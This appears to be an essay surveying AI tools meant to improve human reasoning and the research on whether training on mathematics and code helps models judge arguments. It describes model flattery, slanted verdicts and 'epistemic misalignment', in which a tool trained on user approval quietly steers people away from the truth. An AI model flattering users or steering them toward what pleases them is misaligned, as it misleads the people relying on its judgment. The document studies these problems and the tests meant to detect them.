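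The honest friend proposal uses two prompts to counter flattery. The first draws out harsh criticism, for example by telling the model that an enemy wrote the draft. The second asks the model to pass on that criticism as a sympathetic but straight-talking friend would. This sets one bias against another, and the two may not cancel out, so a variant has models argue, out of the user's view, about whether each criticism is a serious concern. It then shows the user the strongest case on each side.

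That variant comes close to steelmanning, but none of these proposals is mainly a tool for stating a position at its strongest. The crux finder does something related by questioning two people separately, drafting a summary of where and why they differ, and revising it in response to comments from each. A summary that both people accept is probably fair to them, but it may not contain the best argument for either view, because they may not know it.

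### What people built

About 40 people came to the hackathon, and *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* describes the nine projects the judges saw, mostly in comments by Austin Chen, one of the organizers. One of the three winners, by Panda Smith and Charlie George of Elicit, looked for errors serious enough to justify retracting a scientific paper. It judged each paper on its reasoning alone, without information about the authors or the journal, and the pair ran it on 100 papers instead of showing one or two flattering cases. A reader who later tried it on a paper from their own recent work got a 90 percent retraction score, though the tool found nothing wrong with the rest of the paper. A second run gave 85 percent, so rerunning the tool would not have exposed a false alarm.

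Another participant, Tilman Bayer, applied the idea of the crux finder to a weekly debate between a conservative and a liberal columnist in the *New York Times*. He had a model look for "double cruxes", claims on which both people's conclusions depend. He reported that the results held up well in informal checks.

Oliver Habryka's entry illustrates Finnveden's warning about better models. He wrote a prompt that made GPT-4.5 push back instead of agreeing with him. Within months he was mostly using o3, and he found the prompt less helpful there. Another user found that it made Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers longer and added forced references. But a third user got much better criticism of a technical paper from Claude with the prompt than without it. The prompt had taken less than a day to write, so little work was lost.

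Gooen released a more lasting tool in December 2025. *Announcing RoastMyPost* (Gooen, 2025) describes an application that runs separate checks on the facts, reasoning, arithmetic, links and forecasts in a blog post or research document of 200 to about 10,000 words. Gooen warns that it raises a significant number of false alarms. He recommends using it to find passages that a person should look at, and advises against treating its results as authoritative. This is a modest claim compared with his argument ten months earlier that trustworthy AI intellectuals were within reach, although he had also predicted that early versions would be mediocre.

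Funders tried to help people turn prototypes into organizations. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) ran a twelve-week *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* for people building tools for reasoning and coordination. It offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 and office space in the San Francisco Bay Area. FLF hoped such tools would help leaders avoid "catastrophic errors of judgement" about AI. Several of the projects continued after the fellowship, some with FLF's support.

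In 2026 FLF set aside about $200,000 for a competition, announced in *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs*. Entrants had to design AI workflows that turn a tangled body of evidence into a structured record that other people can check and extend. The three test cases were the origin of COVID-19, the fear that the Large Hadron Collider might create dangerous black holes, and the health effects of eggs. The black-hole question is essentially settled, so the task is to find what the reassuring answer depends on. The question about eggs is so vague that much of the task is deciding what to ask. On COVID-19, six independent analyses had used the same evidence and the same branch of probability theory, but their results spanned 23 orders of magnitude. The competition's *Judging Criteria* include whether an entry helps a thoughtful person more than an ordinary AI research tool would, and whether it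 shows which evidence drives the conclusion.

### Rhetoric highlighting on one paragraph

Forethought breaks rhetoric highlighting into five steps. To see what they involve, take an invented passage from a newspaper column:

> Only someone who has never met a struggling four-year-old could oppose free preschool. A study of 1,200 children has proved that preschool makes a child twice as likely to finish school. Every year the government delays, it condemns thousands more to failure.

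The tool first lists the explicit claims, such as the doubled chance of finishing school, and the implied ones, such as the suggestion that opponents know nothing about poor children.

It then retrieves the study. Suppose the study reports that 90 percent of the children who went to preschool finished school, compared with 80 percent of the others, with the caveat that families chose whether to enroll. The columnist has misread the true statement that preschool children were half as likely to drop out (10 percent compared with 20). They were only about 1.13 times as likely to finish.

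In the third step, classifiers trained on different rhetorical faults examine each sentence. They might label the opening as an attack on opponents, the second sentence as a misrepresented source and "condemns" as loaded language. Next, the tool judges how much each fault matters. The misreported study matters most because it is the only evidence in the passage. Last, the tool decides what to show. It might highlight the second sentence strongly and add a note giving the real percentages and the caution about families. It might also underline the first sentence faintly and leave the third unmarked to avoid overwhelming the reader with notes.

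Some of the steps are much easier to check than others. A reader can compare the column with the study in a minute. But there is no answer key for whether "condemns" is manipulation or a fair word for a serious harm, and people who favor free preschool will tend to judge it differently from people who oppose it. Developers could train the classifiers on human labels, but those labels would contain the same disagreements that argument raters already have.

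Rhetoric highlighting also finds only misleading passages, so a paragraph with no highlights may still have a poorly supported conclusion. If the columnist corrected the figures and softened the language, the highlights would disappear, but the columnist would still not have addressed whether the money would do more good in primary schools.

Cost limits how widely people could use AI to check what they read. Forethought assumes five model calls per sentence at 1,000 tokens each. An hour's reading, at 30 pages of 20 sentences, would therefore take 3 million tokens, which cost at least $1 in late 2025 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars with the best models. Most people couldn't pay that for everything they read, but a publisher could easily afford to check an article once before thousands of people read it. Arizona State University's *When facts aren't enough* describes a working prototype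 of a similar tool, which underlines vague statements in purple and misrepresentations of an opponent's view in red. Readers can open further layers with evidence and counterarguments.

### Testing the adviser

A highlighter inherits the biases of the model it uses. Epistemic virtue evaluations would measure these biases, and publishing the scores would let users choose better models and give developers a target.

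Several of the measures need no answer key. One is the "flip test", which uses the kind of prompt edit that Karvonen and colleagues made. The evaluator replaces the model's own developer with a rival in the prompt, or reverses the user's stated opinion, and checks whether the verdict changes. Because flip tests need no answer key, they work on contested questions, including moral ones. But they measure only consistency, so a model that gives the same foolish verdict in both versions passes.

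For calibration, Forethought proposes "proper scoring rules", under which a model does best on average by stating the probability it really assigns. The best-known rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Suppose a model believes an event is 80 percent likely. If it says 0.8, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. If it claims certainty, its expected score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.20, which is worse. The rule therefore discourages bluffing, while tests that give credit only for right answers reward it. Like the penalty for wrong answers, though, the rule works only where somebody eventually learns the outcome.

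Forethought suggests a "pedantic mode" to make models more precise. A program would extract every claim that a careful reader could attribute to the model and check each against sources, with penalties for sentences that someone could read as false. *Hackathon categories* proposes measuring inaccuracy in "microlies", on a scale where a blatant falsehood counts as one lie and a slight distortion as a small fraction of one. Such checks could make a model's factual statements more careful, but they would do less for its inferences, since a series of exactly true statements can still support a bad conclusion.

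### Whether the models are good enough

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* says that the quality of the underlying models was the central bottleneck in 2024, but that by April 2026 many useful tools could probably run on existing models, and the main thing missing was the effort to build them. Forethought's researchers expect AI to take over much of that effort too. Progress would then depend on access to computing power, on whether people trust and adopt the right tools, and on ground truth, an independent standard for telling good output from bad.

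Ground truth matters more the better a tool has to be. Forethought expects most tools to reach a useful level by relying on the generally sensible judgment of existing models. Making a tool excellent is harder when developers can't tell whether a change improved it. Forecasting tools largely avoid this problem because developers can check forecasts against what happens. For tools that track misinformation, the bigger worry is that people will come to trust a mediocre or slanted one and never switch. Conceptual research is the hardest case because people are bad at telling whether a clarification is real or merely satisfying. Training a tool on their approval could make it steer users away from the truth without anyone noticing, which Forethought calls epistemic misalignment.

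This is the judgment of people who work on such tools, and they offer no measurements to support it. The false alarms in RoastMyPost suggest that model quality still seriously limited error-checking in December 2025, at least with the models and prompts it used. Forethought itself says model quality still limits how good the tools can be. When a reader asked whether people would trust the models not to be subtly biased, a reply in Forethought's newsletter conceded that doubts about bias might still hold back some applications. The claim is more convincing for tools like the citation checker, where a user can quickly reject a mistaken flag, than for tools whose verdicts the user has to take on trust.

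The proposals give reasoning training very little credit. Finnveden wrote before o1 appeared. At the hackathon, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit said the field had become workable because models were now good and cheap enough to check every sentence of a document, and because AI coding tools had made prototypes easy to build. Gooen points to progress in language models generally, and Forethought to better "underlying AI systems". Forethought attributes the skill of coding agents to the ready supply of ground truth in programming, and does not suggest that this skill carries over to judging arguments.

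The clearest exception is Smith, who expected "modern reasoning models" to catch some bad papers easily and was surprised by how many there were, according to *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*. Bayer also used a reasoning model, an early version of Google's Gemini, after trying several combinations of model and prompt. Neither project compared a model with and without reasoning training. Commercial models differ in size, data and several kinds of training at once, so people who build tools with them have little reason to ask which of these differences helped. The usefulness of these tools is therefore not evidence that training on mathematics and code improves the evaluation of arguments.

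### The objection from verifiability

Critics of the whole program argue that AI improves quickly only where someone can verify the results. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, holds a version of this view. According to *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, he thinks that AI abilities are skewed even more than human ones toward short, easily verified tasks, and that models are worse than people at philosophy. If he is right, better models will give the world more technology but not much more wisdom about how to use it, which is the imbalance Finnveden feared.

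In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that verifying a scientific theory can take decades or centuries, and that the better theory may make worse predictions in the meantime. Training that rewards accurate predictions this year could therefore reward the wrong theory.

In the first of two replies, Gooen argues that programming also involves much that is hard to verify. Tests show whether code runs correctly, but no test fully measures whether it is simple, well documented, easy to maintain or a good fit with the rest of a large program. Models have improved at these things too.

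This refutes the claim that AI improves only where a program can check the answer, but it leaves open what caused the improvement. Models also learn from human examples and human ratings, which seem to have improved R1's general helpfulness more than RLVR did and may also explain the good documentation. Documentation and organization are also related to qualities that tests can check, since badly organized code tends to break when someone changes it, whereas moral and strategic arguments have no such connection to a test.

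His second reply is that people can test strategic judgment indirectly. He suggests having an AI predict what particular experts would conclude about a strategic question after deliberating, having it play strategy games such as *Civilization V*, and scoring its forecasts. For lighter checks, evaluators could look for contradictions and factual errors, compare the answers of larger and smaller models, verify any mathematics, and require detailed reasons for surprising claims.

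Each of these tests measures something slightly different from good judgment. An AI that predicts experts perfectly will repeat their mistakes. *Civilization V* has fixed rules and a winner, so skill at it might not transfer to other tasks, just as skill at chess mostly doesn't. An AI can be consistently wrong, and comparing models of different sizes helps only if the larger one has better judgment on the question. Forecasting comes closest to measuring good judgment, because the future does not depend on what the experts or the developers believe, but it doesn't test views about what ought to happen.

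Gooen adds that human intellectuals face the same difficulty, and that people trust many of them on little evidence. That seems fair, and it lowers the standard an AI must meet to be useful, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether a particular AI meets it.

### What experiments could settle

Transfer experiments can test part of this dispute by comparing the same model before and after RLVR on tasks outside mathematics and code. The title of the essay that reports Dai's view suggests that the best model for philosophy may be one saved partway through training, which would mean that the later stages make the model worse at it. The Conceptual Reasoning Index scores how well models evaluate arguments whose conclusions are contested.

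Tools are easier to test than theories about training. An evaluator can plant known errors in sound documents, then count how many a checker finds and how many false alarms it raises. To test whether a tool helps people, researchers can give it to a random half of a group, ask everyone to predict future events, and later compare the two halves' accuracy. Stuhlmüller told the hackathon's participants that their main challenge was to know whether a tool improves people's thinking or is merely enjoyable to use. An experiment like this would settle that for factual questions. Users' own reports would not settle it, because a persuasive tool gets good reviews whether or not it is right.

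The *AI Philosophy Competition* is testing AI on harder material. It accepted essays written mainly by AI until October 31, 2026, each with a report on how the entrant produced it. A committee of philosophers that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge the essays, and results are due at the end of January 2027. The judges can assess whether an essay is good philosophy, but not whether its conclusions are true. The quality of a strong winning essay might also come more from human guidance or general training than from reinforcement learning.

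None of these tests can establish whether a moral conclusion is correct. An experiment can show that a model's moral verdicts are stable, that they agree with those of a chosen group of people, or that people on both sides recognize their own view in its summary. Someone who thinks the group is mistaken has no reason to treat agreement with it as evidence that the verdicts are correct.

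## Whether training on mathematics and code improves other reasoning

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code can make a model better at judging arguments only if it teaches something that also applies to arguments. On one view, it teaches general habits, such as working in steps, checking each step and backing up after a mistake, which are also needed to evaluate the preschool argument. On another view, it improves skills specific to mathematics and code, such as seeing that an equation factors or that a loop will run once too often. These skills don't help a model decide whether a government has a duty to poor children.

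Researchers can study this by training a model on one kind of problem and testing it on another. Several groups have done so since 2025, but none tested their models on contested arguments.

### The cases for and against generalization

Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Nathan Lambert predicted in his newsletter Interconnects that reasoning models would improve in many areas beyond mathematics and code. *Why reasoning models will generalize* argues that a chain of thought lets a model, which produces one token at a time, split a problem into small pieces and keep intermediate results where it can read them again. None of this is specific to mathematics. Lambert also describes reasoning training as practice in spending more computation on harder problems, which should help with almost any task. He expected the models to stay uneven, and strongest where answers can be checked, but thought there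 would be ample evidence of broader improvement by the end of 2025.

His early evidence was only suggestive. R1 had topped leaderboards for creative writing and humor, but DeepSeek had also trained it on writing examples and with reward models. OpenAI had used reasoning training to make its models apply safety policies in unfamiliar situations. But during that training a language model graded how well each answer applied the policies, so the models had practiced the skill directly rather than carrying it over from mathematics.

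AI companies also behave as if transfer were limited. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of firms that build environments where AI can practice skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. If skills transferred freely from mathematics, there would be less demand for these environments, though direct practice might still be worth buying. The environments are also a reason not to assume that AI's current weaknesses will last. The blog Philosophical Multicore argues that extrapolating from the past few years should lead us to expect AI to acquire the skills it lacks. That may well be right, but developers need some way to reward a skill if they want to train it directly.

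In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wei Dai says he has warned for several years that AI could be especially bad at philosophy and long-term strategy. He argues that training requires either enormous amounts of data or fast, cheap feedback, and that these fields have neither. He adds that nobody understands well how philosophers make progress.

Dai's earlier post, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, compares philosophy with a weakness of image generators, which could paint fine landscapes but gave people six fingers. Good philosophy is scarce in training data, as good pictures of hands were. Dai thought the problem with hands was solvable because anyone can recognize a bad hand and developers could always photograph more, remedies that philosophy lacks. Image generators did later get much better at hands. A commenter objected that models might learn philosophical skill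 from the existing literature and from human ratings, and that people would notice if they hadn't. Dai replied that he was uncertain about much of this, which left considerable risk.

His comments also contain a more specific reason for doubt. The objections to an argument, the replies to them and the replies to those replies form a tree that grows exponentially. With three responses to every point, the fifth round alone contains 243. No one can explore the whole tree, so philosophers have to judge which branches deserve attention. Even those who have read the same literature reach different conclusions. A model that checks each step carefully might still choose the wrong branches to explore. In the preschool case, it might examine the three premises thoroughly and never consider spending the money on primary-school teachers.

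Dai has also considered the opposite possibility, that AI might speed up philosophy more than science because philosophers, unlike scientists, don't have to wait for experiments. He says he is unsure what follows from this.

Lambert predicts that reasoning models will improve outside mathematics. Dai fears that they will improve more slowly there than in mathematics, and that their arguments will become convincing faster than they become sound. Both could be right. The experiments mainly test Lambert's prediction.

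### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Most of the models that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other tasks. Gains carried over more in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate written solutions.

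Since those models differed in many other ways, the researchers then ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Another was trained to imitate a larger model's chains of thought, using only those that ended in a correct answer.

| Average score (%) | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
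|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, code, planning, medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense, spotting fabrications | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where this table has 51.0, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

The averages make the transfer from mathematics alone look stronger than it is. About two thirds of the gain in the second row comes from a planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The low starting score suggests that the base model often failed to give its answer in the required form. On the medical exam, the score rose only from 37.6 to 40.2. In the third row, reinforcement learning did much better than imitation mainly because imitation lowered the score so much.

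The researchers also found that, in mathematical answers, reinforcement learning mostly made logical connectives such as "but" and "so" more likely, whereas imitation changed the likelihood of many words irrelevant to the task. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning teaches general habits, although a model that writes "but" more often may not be better at finding good objections.

The 2026 ICML version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* revises the explanation. It reports that transfer depends on whether the model learns from its own answers or from someone else's. Training on a model's own answers transferred well even when the training signal was supervised rather than a reward. If so, reinforcement learning may transfer better simply because it trains the model on answers it already tends to write, which disturbs its other abilities less.

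### Law, medicine and logic puzzles

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from tests that included law, medicine and finance. They compared 18 open models with the same models before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points in the domains the models had trained on and fell by an average of 3.2 points elsewhere. Outside their training domains, twelve of the models lost accuracy, three of them by more than 20 points, but one gained 24.

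They also ran a controlled experiment with a small model of 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training changes). They trained one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems, another on 40,000 programming problems and a third on 40,000 questions that depend on knowledge of other subjects. The mathematics copy improved at mathematics and programming but got worse at the tests of law, medicine, finance and fact-checking. The programming copy also got worse at those tests. The copy trained on knowledge questions improved at mathematics but, more surprisingly, got worse at those tests too.

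Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and code proceed by definite logical steps, while a legal or financial question may require interpreting a long document or weighing conflicting evidence. Most argument evaluation outside mathematics is closer to the legal and financial questions in this respect. If the explanation is right, training on mathematics would do little to improve it, and training on questions with answer keys in neighboring subjects might not help much either.

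However, some of these tests may have measured how well models followed a format more than how well they reasoned. One of the 18 models, trained on financial data, fell from 3.3 to 1.3 percent on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are "yes", "no" and "maybe". Random guessing would score about 33 percent, so the scoring program presumably failed to recognize most of the model's answers.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, separated the domains more finely. Their dataset, GURU, contains 92,000 automatically checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. The models improved substantially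 at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from another domain, but they improved much at logic, simulation and table questions only when trained on those domains directly.

The researchers suggest that base models were already trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so any reinforcement learning can bring out what they learned, while the other three domains require the model to learn something new. MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where many of the researchers work, concludes in *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025) that "reasoning" in AI is a collection of skills specific to each domain.

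The logic puzzles are the most telling case because they seem to need the habits that mathematics is supposed to teach. In a zebra puzzle, the solver combines clues, such as who lives next to whom, until only one arrangement is possible. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of GURU scored 39.4 percent on these puzzles, while two models of the same size that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics scored 1.0 and 0.6 percent. Part of this difference is probably due to format again, since the test gives partial credit and even a careless solver should get some of the arrangement right. Still, a model that had thoroughly learned from mathematics to check its steps should score higher than these two did.

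Training on harder mathematics problems did not improve transfer to programming. When Cheng and colleagues replaced mathematics problems of mixed difficulty with mostly difficult ones, the score on the AIME, a mathematics exam, rose from 15.8 to 21.7 percent, but the score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming tasks, fell from 82.3 to 73.1 percent.

### Where the problems come from and what earns the reward

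Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually differs from reinforcement learning on conversation in both the prompts and the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?* (May 2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, taken from mathematics competitions, a multi-subject collection of questions or ordinary chat. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model that scored the whole response without seeing the correct answer.

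| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Multi-subject, checked answers | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Multi-subject, reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

MATH500 is a mathematics test, and the other two columns show how often a judge model rated the trained model's answers to open-ended requests above a reference model's. MATH500 scores hardly depended on the training. A model trained only on chat, without any correct answers, did about as well as one trained on mathematics. The quality of open-ended answers depended a good deal on both the prompts and the reward.

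In Yin and colleagues' experiments, training on checked mathematics answers alone produced about 45 percent of the largest gain on AlpacaEval and about 71 percent of the largest gain on Arena-Hard. Adding a reward model helped little on mathematics prompts and much more on prompts that allowed different kinds of answer. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that open-ended gains require a reward model, and they give some support to Lambert's view.

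The higher open-ended scores may not reflect better reasoning. A base model is bad at conversation partly because it has had little practice at answering a request and then stopping, and any reinforcement learning gives it that practice. The answer the judge model preferred also may not have been the better-reasoned one. For mathematics, the researchers checked that the gains were real. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6 percent of answers to about 20 percent, and formatting errors had been rare from the start. They report no comparable analysis of the open-ended answers, which would be much harder to do.

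### Why the results disagree

The choice of tests accounts for much of the disagreement. Huan and colleagues found broad transfer to "other reasoning", but two of the four tests in that category covered programming and graduate-level science, which are close to mathematics. Hu and colleagues also found transfer from mathematics to code. The two groups' results are fairly close where they tested similar subjects, since the gain on Huan's medical exam was under three points.

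The starting model probably matters too. Hu and colleagues began their main experiment with a model already trained to imitate R1's chains of thought. If R1 had general habits of checking and backtracking, this model may have had them as well, and further training on mathematics could only specialize it. The other three groups began with base models, which had more to gain from any training. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a Llama model that had not imitated R1, its accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points instead of falling by 1.8. They describe generalization as weak in both cases, which is fair.

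Model size explains less of the conflict between these results than one might expect, at least between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues saw nearly the same pattern of transfer at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the domains they had trained on, without a matching gain elsewhere. Imitation and reinforcement learning clearly have different side effects, but all four groups used reinforcement learning in the experiments that conflict. Switching to a different reinforcement-learning algorithm changed little in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

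Two results on GPQA Diamond, the science test on which o1 had beaten experts, are harder to reconcile. Training on mathematics alone raised the score of Huan's 14-billion-parameter model from 42.6 to 57.7 percent, while Yin's 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.4 percent both before and after training. The experiments differed in model size, training problems, algorithm and maximum answer length, and nobody has varied these one at a time. The test has only 198 questions, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but a 15-point gain is very unlikely to be.

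It is unclear whether training on mathematics and code would improve argument evaluation. If a skill can improve indirectly because earlier training included a wide range of text, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, argument evaluation would probably improve, since the web is full of essays and debates. But the web is also full of writing about law and medicine, and Hu's models did not improve in those fields. Dai's point about hands applies here too, since a model can be trained on many arguments without being able to tell which are good. Based on the four studies, I think checking whether an inference follows is the part most likely to benefit, because it most resembles the training, and weighing considerations against each other is the least likely.

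### Whether training narrows a model's ideas

A reasoning model might also lose some abilities in training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, which gives a model k attempts at a problem and counts it as solved if at least one is correct. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

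Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance per attempt of solving each of the ten problems on a test. Training raises this chance to 60 percent on eight of the problems but lowers it to zero on the other two. With one attempt at each problem, the base model solves 5 percent of the test on average and the trained model solves 48 percent. With 100 attempts at each, the base model solves over 99 percent on average, since 1 − 0.95^100 is about 0.994, while the trained model solves no more than 80 percent.

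Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. To check whether the base model was just guessing, the researchers read the chains of thought behind its correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems it solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one chain was sound. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, but often stops it from finding others. Imitating a stronger model, however, extended what a model could solve, so imitation seems able to add new skills even while it damages old ones.

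The main reply is that longer training can produce solutions absent from the base model's samples. According to Cheng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this especially in domains where the base model had struggled. Cheng's own results were mixed. On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, as Yue would predict, but at 32 billion parameters the trained model stayed ahead throughout. On zebra puzzles, training extended what both sizes could solve. Making the models choose their words more randomly also recovered some of the lost range, so Cheng and colleagues advise caution in treating pass@k as the limit of what a model can do. Yue's finding therefore seems to hold only for some models, tasks and lengths of training.

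The base model's advantage is often unusable for argument evaluation. A higher pass@k helps only if something can pick the one correct answer out of 128 attempts, and nothing can do that automatically on a contested question. The more reliable model will usually better serve someone who asks once whether the preschool argument is any good. But someone who wants objections can read a list of twenty and recognize a good one, so it helps if the objections differ in substance and not only in wording.

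Pass@k counts solved problems, not distinct ideas, so it does not measure how varied a model's ideas are. Inspecting Intelligence's *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* points out a similar flaw in the usual measures of diversity, which compare words and phrasing. According to the essay, narrowing began before RLVR. Researchers described it in 2022 in models trained on human preferences, and later studies found losses at every stage of training. Some of the lost variety was bad answers, so losing it did no harm. The missing ideas may also only have become unlikely, in which case a user could recover some of them by asking for several candidate answers at once, though nobody knows how many ideas this would recover.

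### The missing comparison

All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and most of the controlled runs used a few thousand problems. Larger companies train for longer and on many kinds of task together, which could help or hurt transfer. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on all six domains usually matched or beat one trained only on the domain being tested. But in Hu's experiment, the gap between gains inside and outside mathematics grew during training, then leveled off. Results from small models are good evidence that transfer can fail, but weaker evidence about how often it fails in frontier models.

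The tests are a bigger obstacle, because a multiple-choice exam provides the question and the possible answers, one of which is right, while an evaluator of arguments has to decide what the question is and think of the possible objections. Frontier models have been getting better at tests of conceptual reasoning, but they differ in too many ways besides RLVR for the trend to show what RLVR contributed.

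A direct test would compare checkpoints, saved copies of one model from different points in its training. According to Inspecting Intelligence, nobody seems to have built an evaluation that makes this comparison for philosophy and other open-ended work. Researchers could start with a single base model and teach it to answer requests in a usable form, so that format does not distort the results as it may have in the studies above. They would then train one copy by RLVR on mathematics and code, and another for the same number of steps with a reward only for following instructions. A third copy, trained on chat with a reward model, would show whether any benefit was particular to RLVR.

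All three copies would then evaluate the same arguments, some with planted flaws. Experts would rate the objections without knowing which copy wrote them. Each copy would also produce a hundred objections to the same argument, and the experts would count how many were distinct. Inspecting Intelligence suggests including questions that a good thinker would not take at face value, such as which moral theory is correct, or why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent, when in fact he did not prove this.

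If RLVR teaches general habits, the copy trained on mathematics and code should find more of the planted flaws than the other copies. Even then, it might not offer better objections from outside the text, which would fit Dai's worry about choosing the right branch.

Most of the training would be cheap, and the experts' time would cost more. Each of Yin's runs on the 4-billion-parameter model took about three hours on one machine with eight GPUs, and Huan's and Cheng's groups have released their trained models, which other researchers could start from.

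Doing the same with a frontier model would need a company's cooperation. Inspecting Intelligence assumes that companies already save intermediate checkpoints, if only to restart interrupted runs, and asks them to keep one from before and after each major kind of training. Comparing these checkpoints still would not isolate the effect of one kind of training, because companies interleave the stages, and a checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning has probably already been trained to imitate chains of thought from earlier reasoning models. If the two checkpoints evaluated arguments equally well, RLVR might teach nothing useful for the task, or the earlier checkpoint might already have gained the same skills from those chains of thought.

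## Reconstructing arguments and finding fallacies

Training on mathematics and code should improve argument reconstruction if it improves any part of argument evaluation, because reconstruction is the part that most resembles writing a proof. A program can check much of a reconstruction, but it cannot check whether the reconstruction matches what the author meant.

### From a paragraph to formulas

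Gregor Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, is training small open models to reconstruct arguments. The models write in Argdown, a simple notation that people can read and programs can parse. His announcement of the project, *Argunauts*, reports only 266 GitHub files containing Argdown, compared with 1.8 million for a common data format, so models have had little training on it. He therefore began by training Llama-3.1-8B on a million examples, half of them about argument analysis, as described in *Argunauts Training Phase I* (2025).

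*Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025) takes a short passage about American elections through four steps. According to the passage, there is evidence that organized money is gaining power in elections, and Super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns) are reshaping the system and giving their donors more power to choose candidates.

1. The model marks the propositions in the text, numbers them, and records that the one about Super PACs supports the one about organized money. A program checks that each number is unique and that the model has not altered the text.
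2. The model draws a map of the argument in Argdown, and a program checks the syntax. In a harder version of the exercise, the program also checks that every marked proposition appears in the map, that everything in the map comes from a marked proposition, and that the links agree.
3. The model writes out the premises and the conclusion.
4. The model translates each statement into a logical formula, and a program tests whether the conclusion follows and whether any premise is irrelevant.

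A map of this argument, slightly shortened, looks like this:

```
[Moneyed interests]: Organized money is gaining power in elections.
  <+ <Super PACs>: Super PACs are reshaping the election system.
```

The sign `<+` marks support, and `<-` would mark an attack. The fourth step produces something like this:

| | Statement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Super PACs are reshaping the election system. | ∃x (Rxa ∧ Fx) |
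| 2 | Super PACs greatly increase their donors' power to choose candidates. | ∀x (Fx → Gx) |
| 3 | If organizations that do this are reshaping the election system, organized money is gaining power in it. | ∃x (Rxa ∧ Gx) → Ha |
| 4 | Organized money is gaining power in the election system. | Ha |

*a* is the election system, R means "is reshaping", F means "is a Super PAC" and G means "increases its donors' power". By statement 1, some Super PAC is reshaping the system, and by statement 2, that Super PAC increases its donors' power. This meets the condition in statement 3, so statement 4 follows.

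Statement 3 is not in the passage, but the reconstruction includes it because the conclusion does not follow without it. Anyone can make any argument valid by adding the premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. "Bananas are yellow; if bananas are yellow, the government should subsidize preschool; so the government should subsidize preschool" is valid. Passing the validity test is therefore no evidence that an argument is good. But adding the premise makes the doubtful step explicit, so a reader can ask, for instance, whether Super PACs add to the power of organized money or only move it from some donors to others.

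The program also doesn't check the model's initial marking of the text. The passage never says "because", and its remark about Super PACs could be an illustration rather than evidence. If the model overlooks a proposition, the later checks will not reveal the omission, since they compare the map with the model's own markings.

Betz turned about 40 checks of this kind into rewards. The model began to produce acceptable lists of premises and conclusion after about 4 of the 128 rounds in this stage of training, and valid formal versions after about 20. It never learned to produce a marked text and a formal version that agreed.

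Betz then gave the trained model a text arguing that school uniforms deter crime and make students safer. Its first two paragraphs contained crime statistics, and its last was about bullying. The model replied that the text contained no argument. When he insisted, it gave three premises about bullying and a sense of belonging, left out the crime figures, and concluded that uniforms deter crime. When he asked for the missing link, it added that a positive school environment is a safer one. Betz concluded that better scores on the exercises do not carry over directly to conversation. A larger model would surely have done better, but the result is a reason to be cautious about rewards based mostly on form.

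### Valid versions that misrepresent the author

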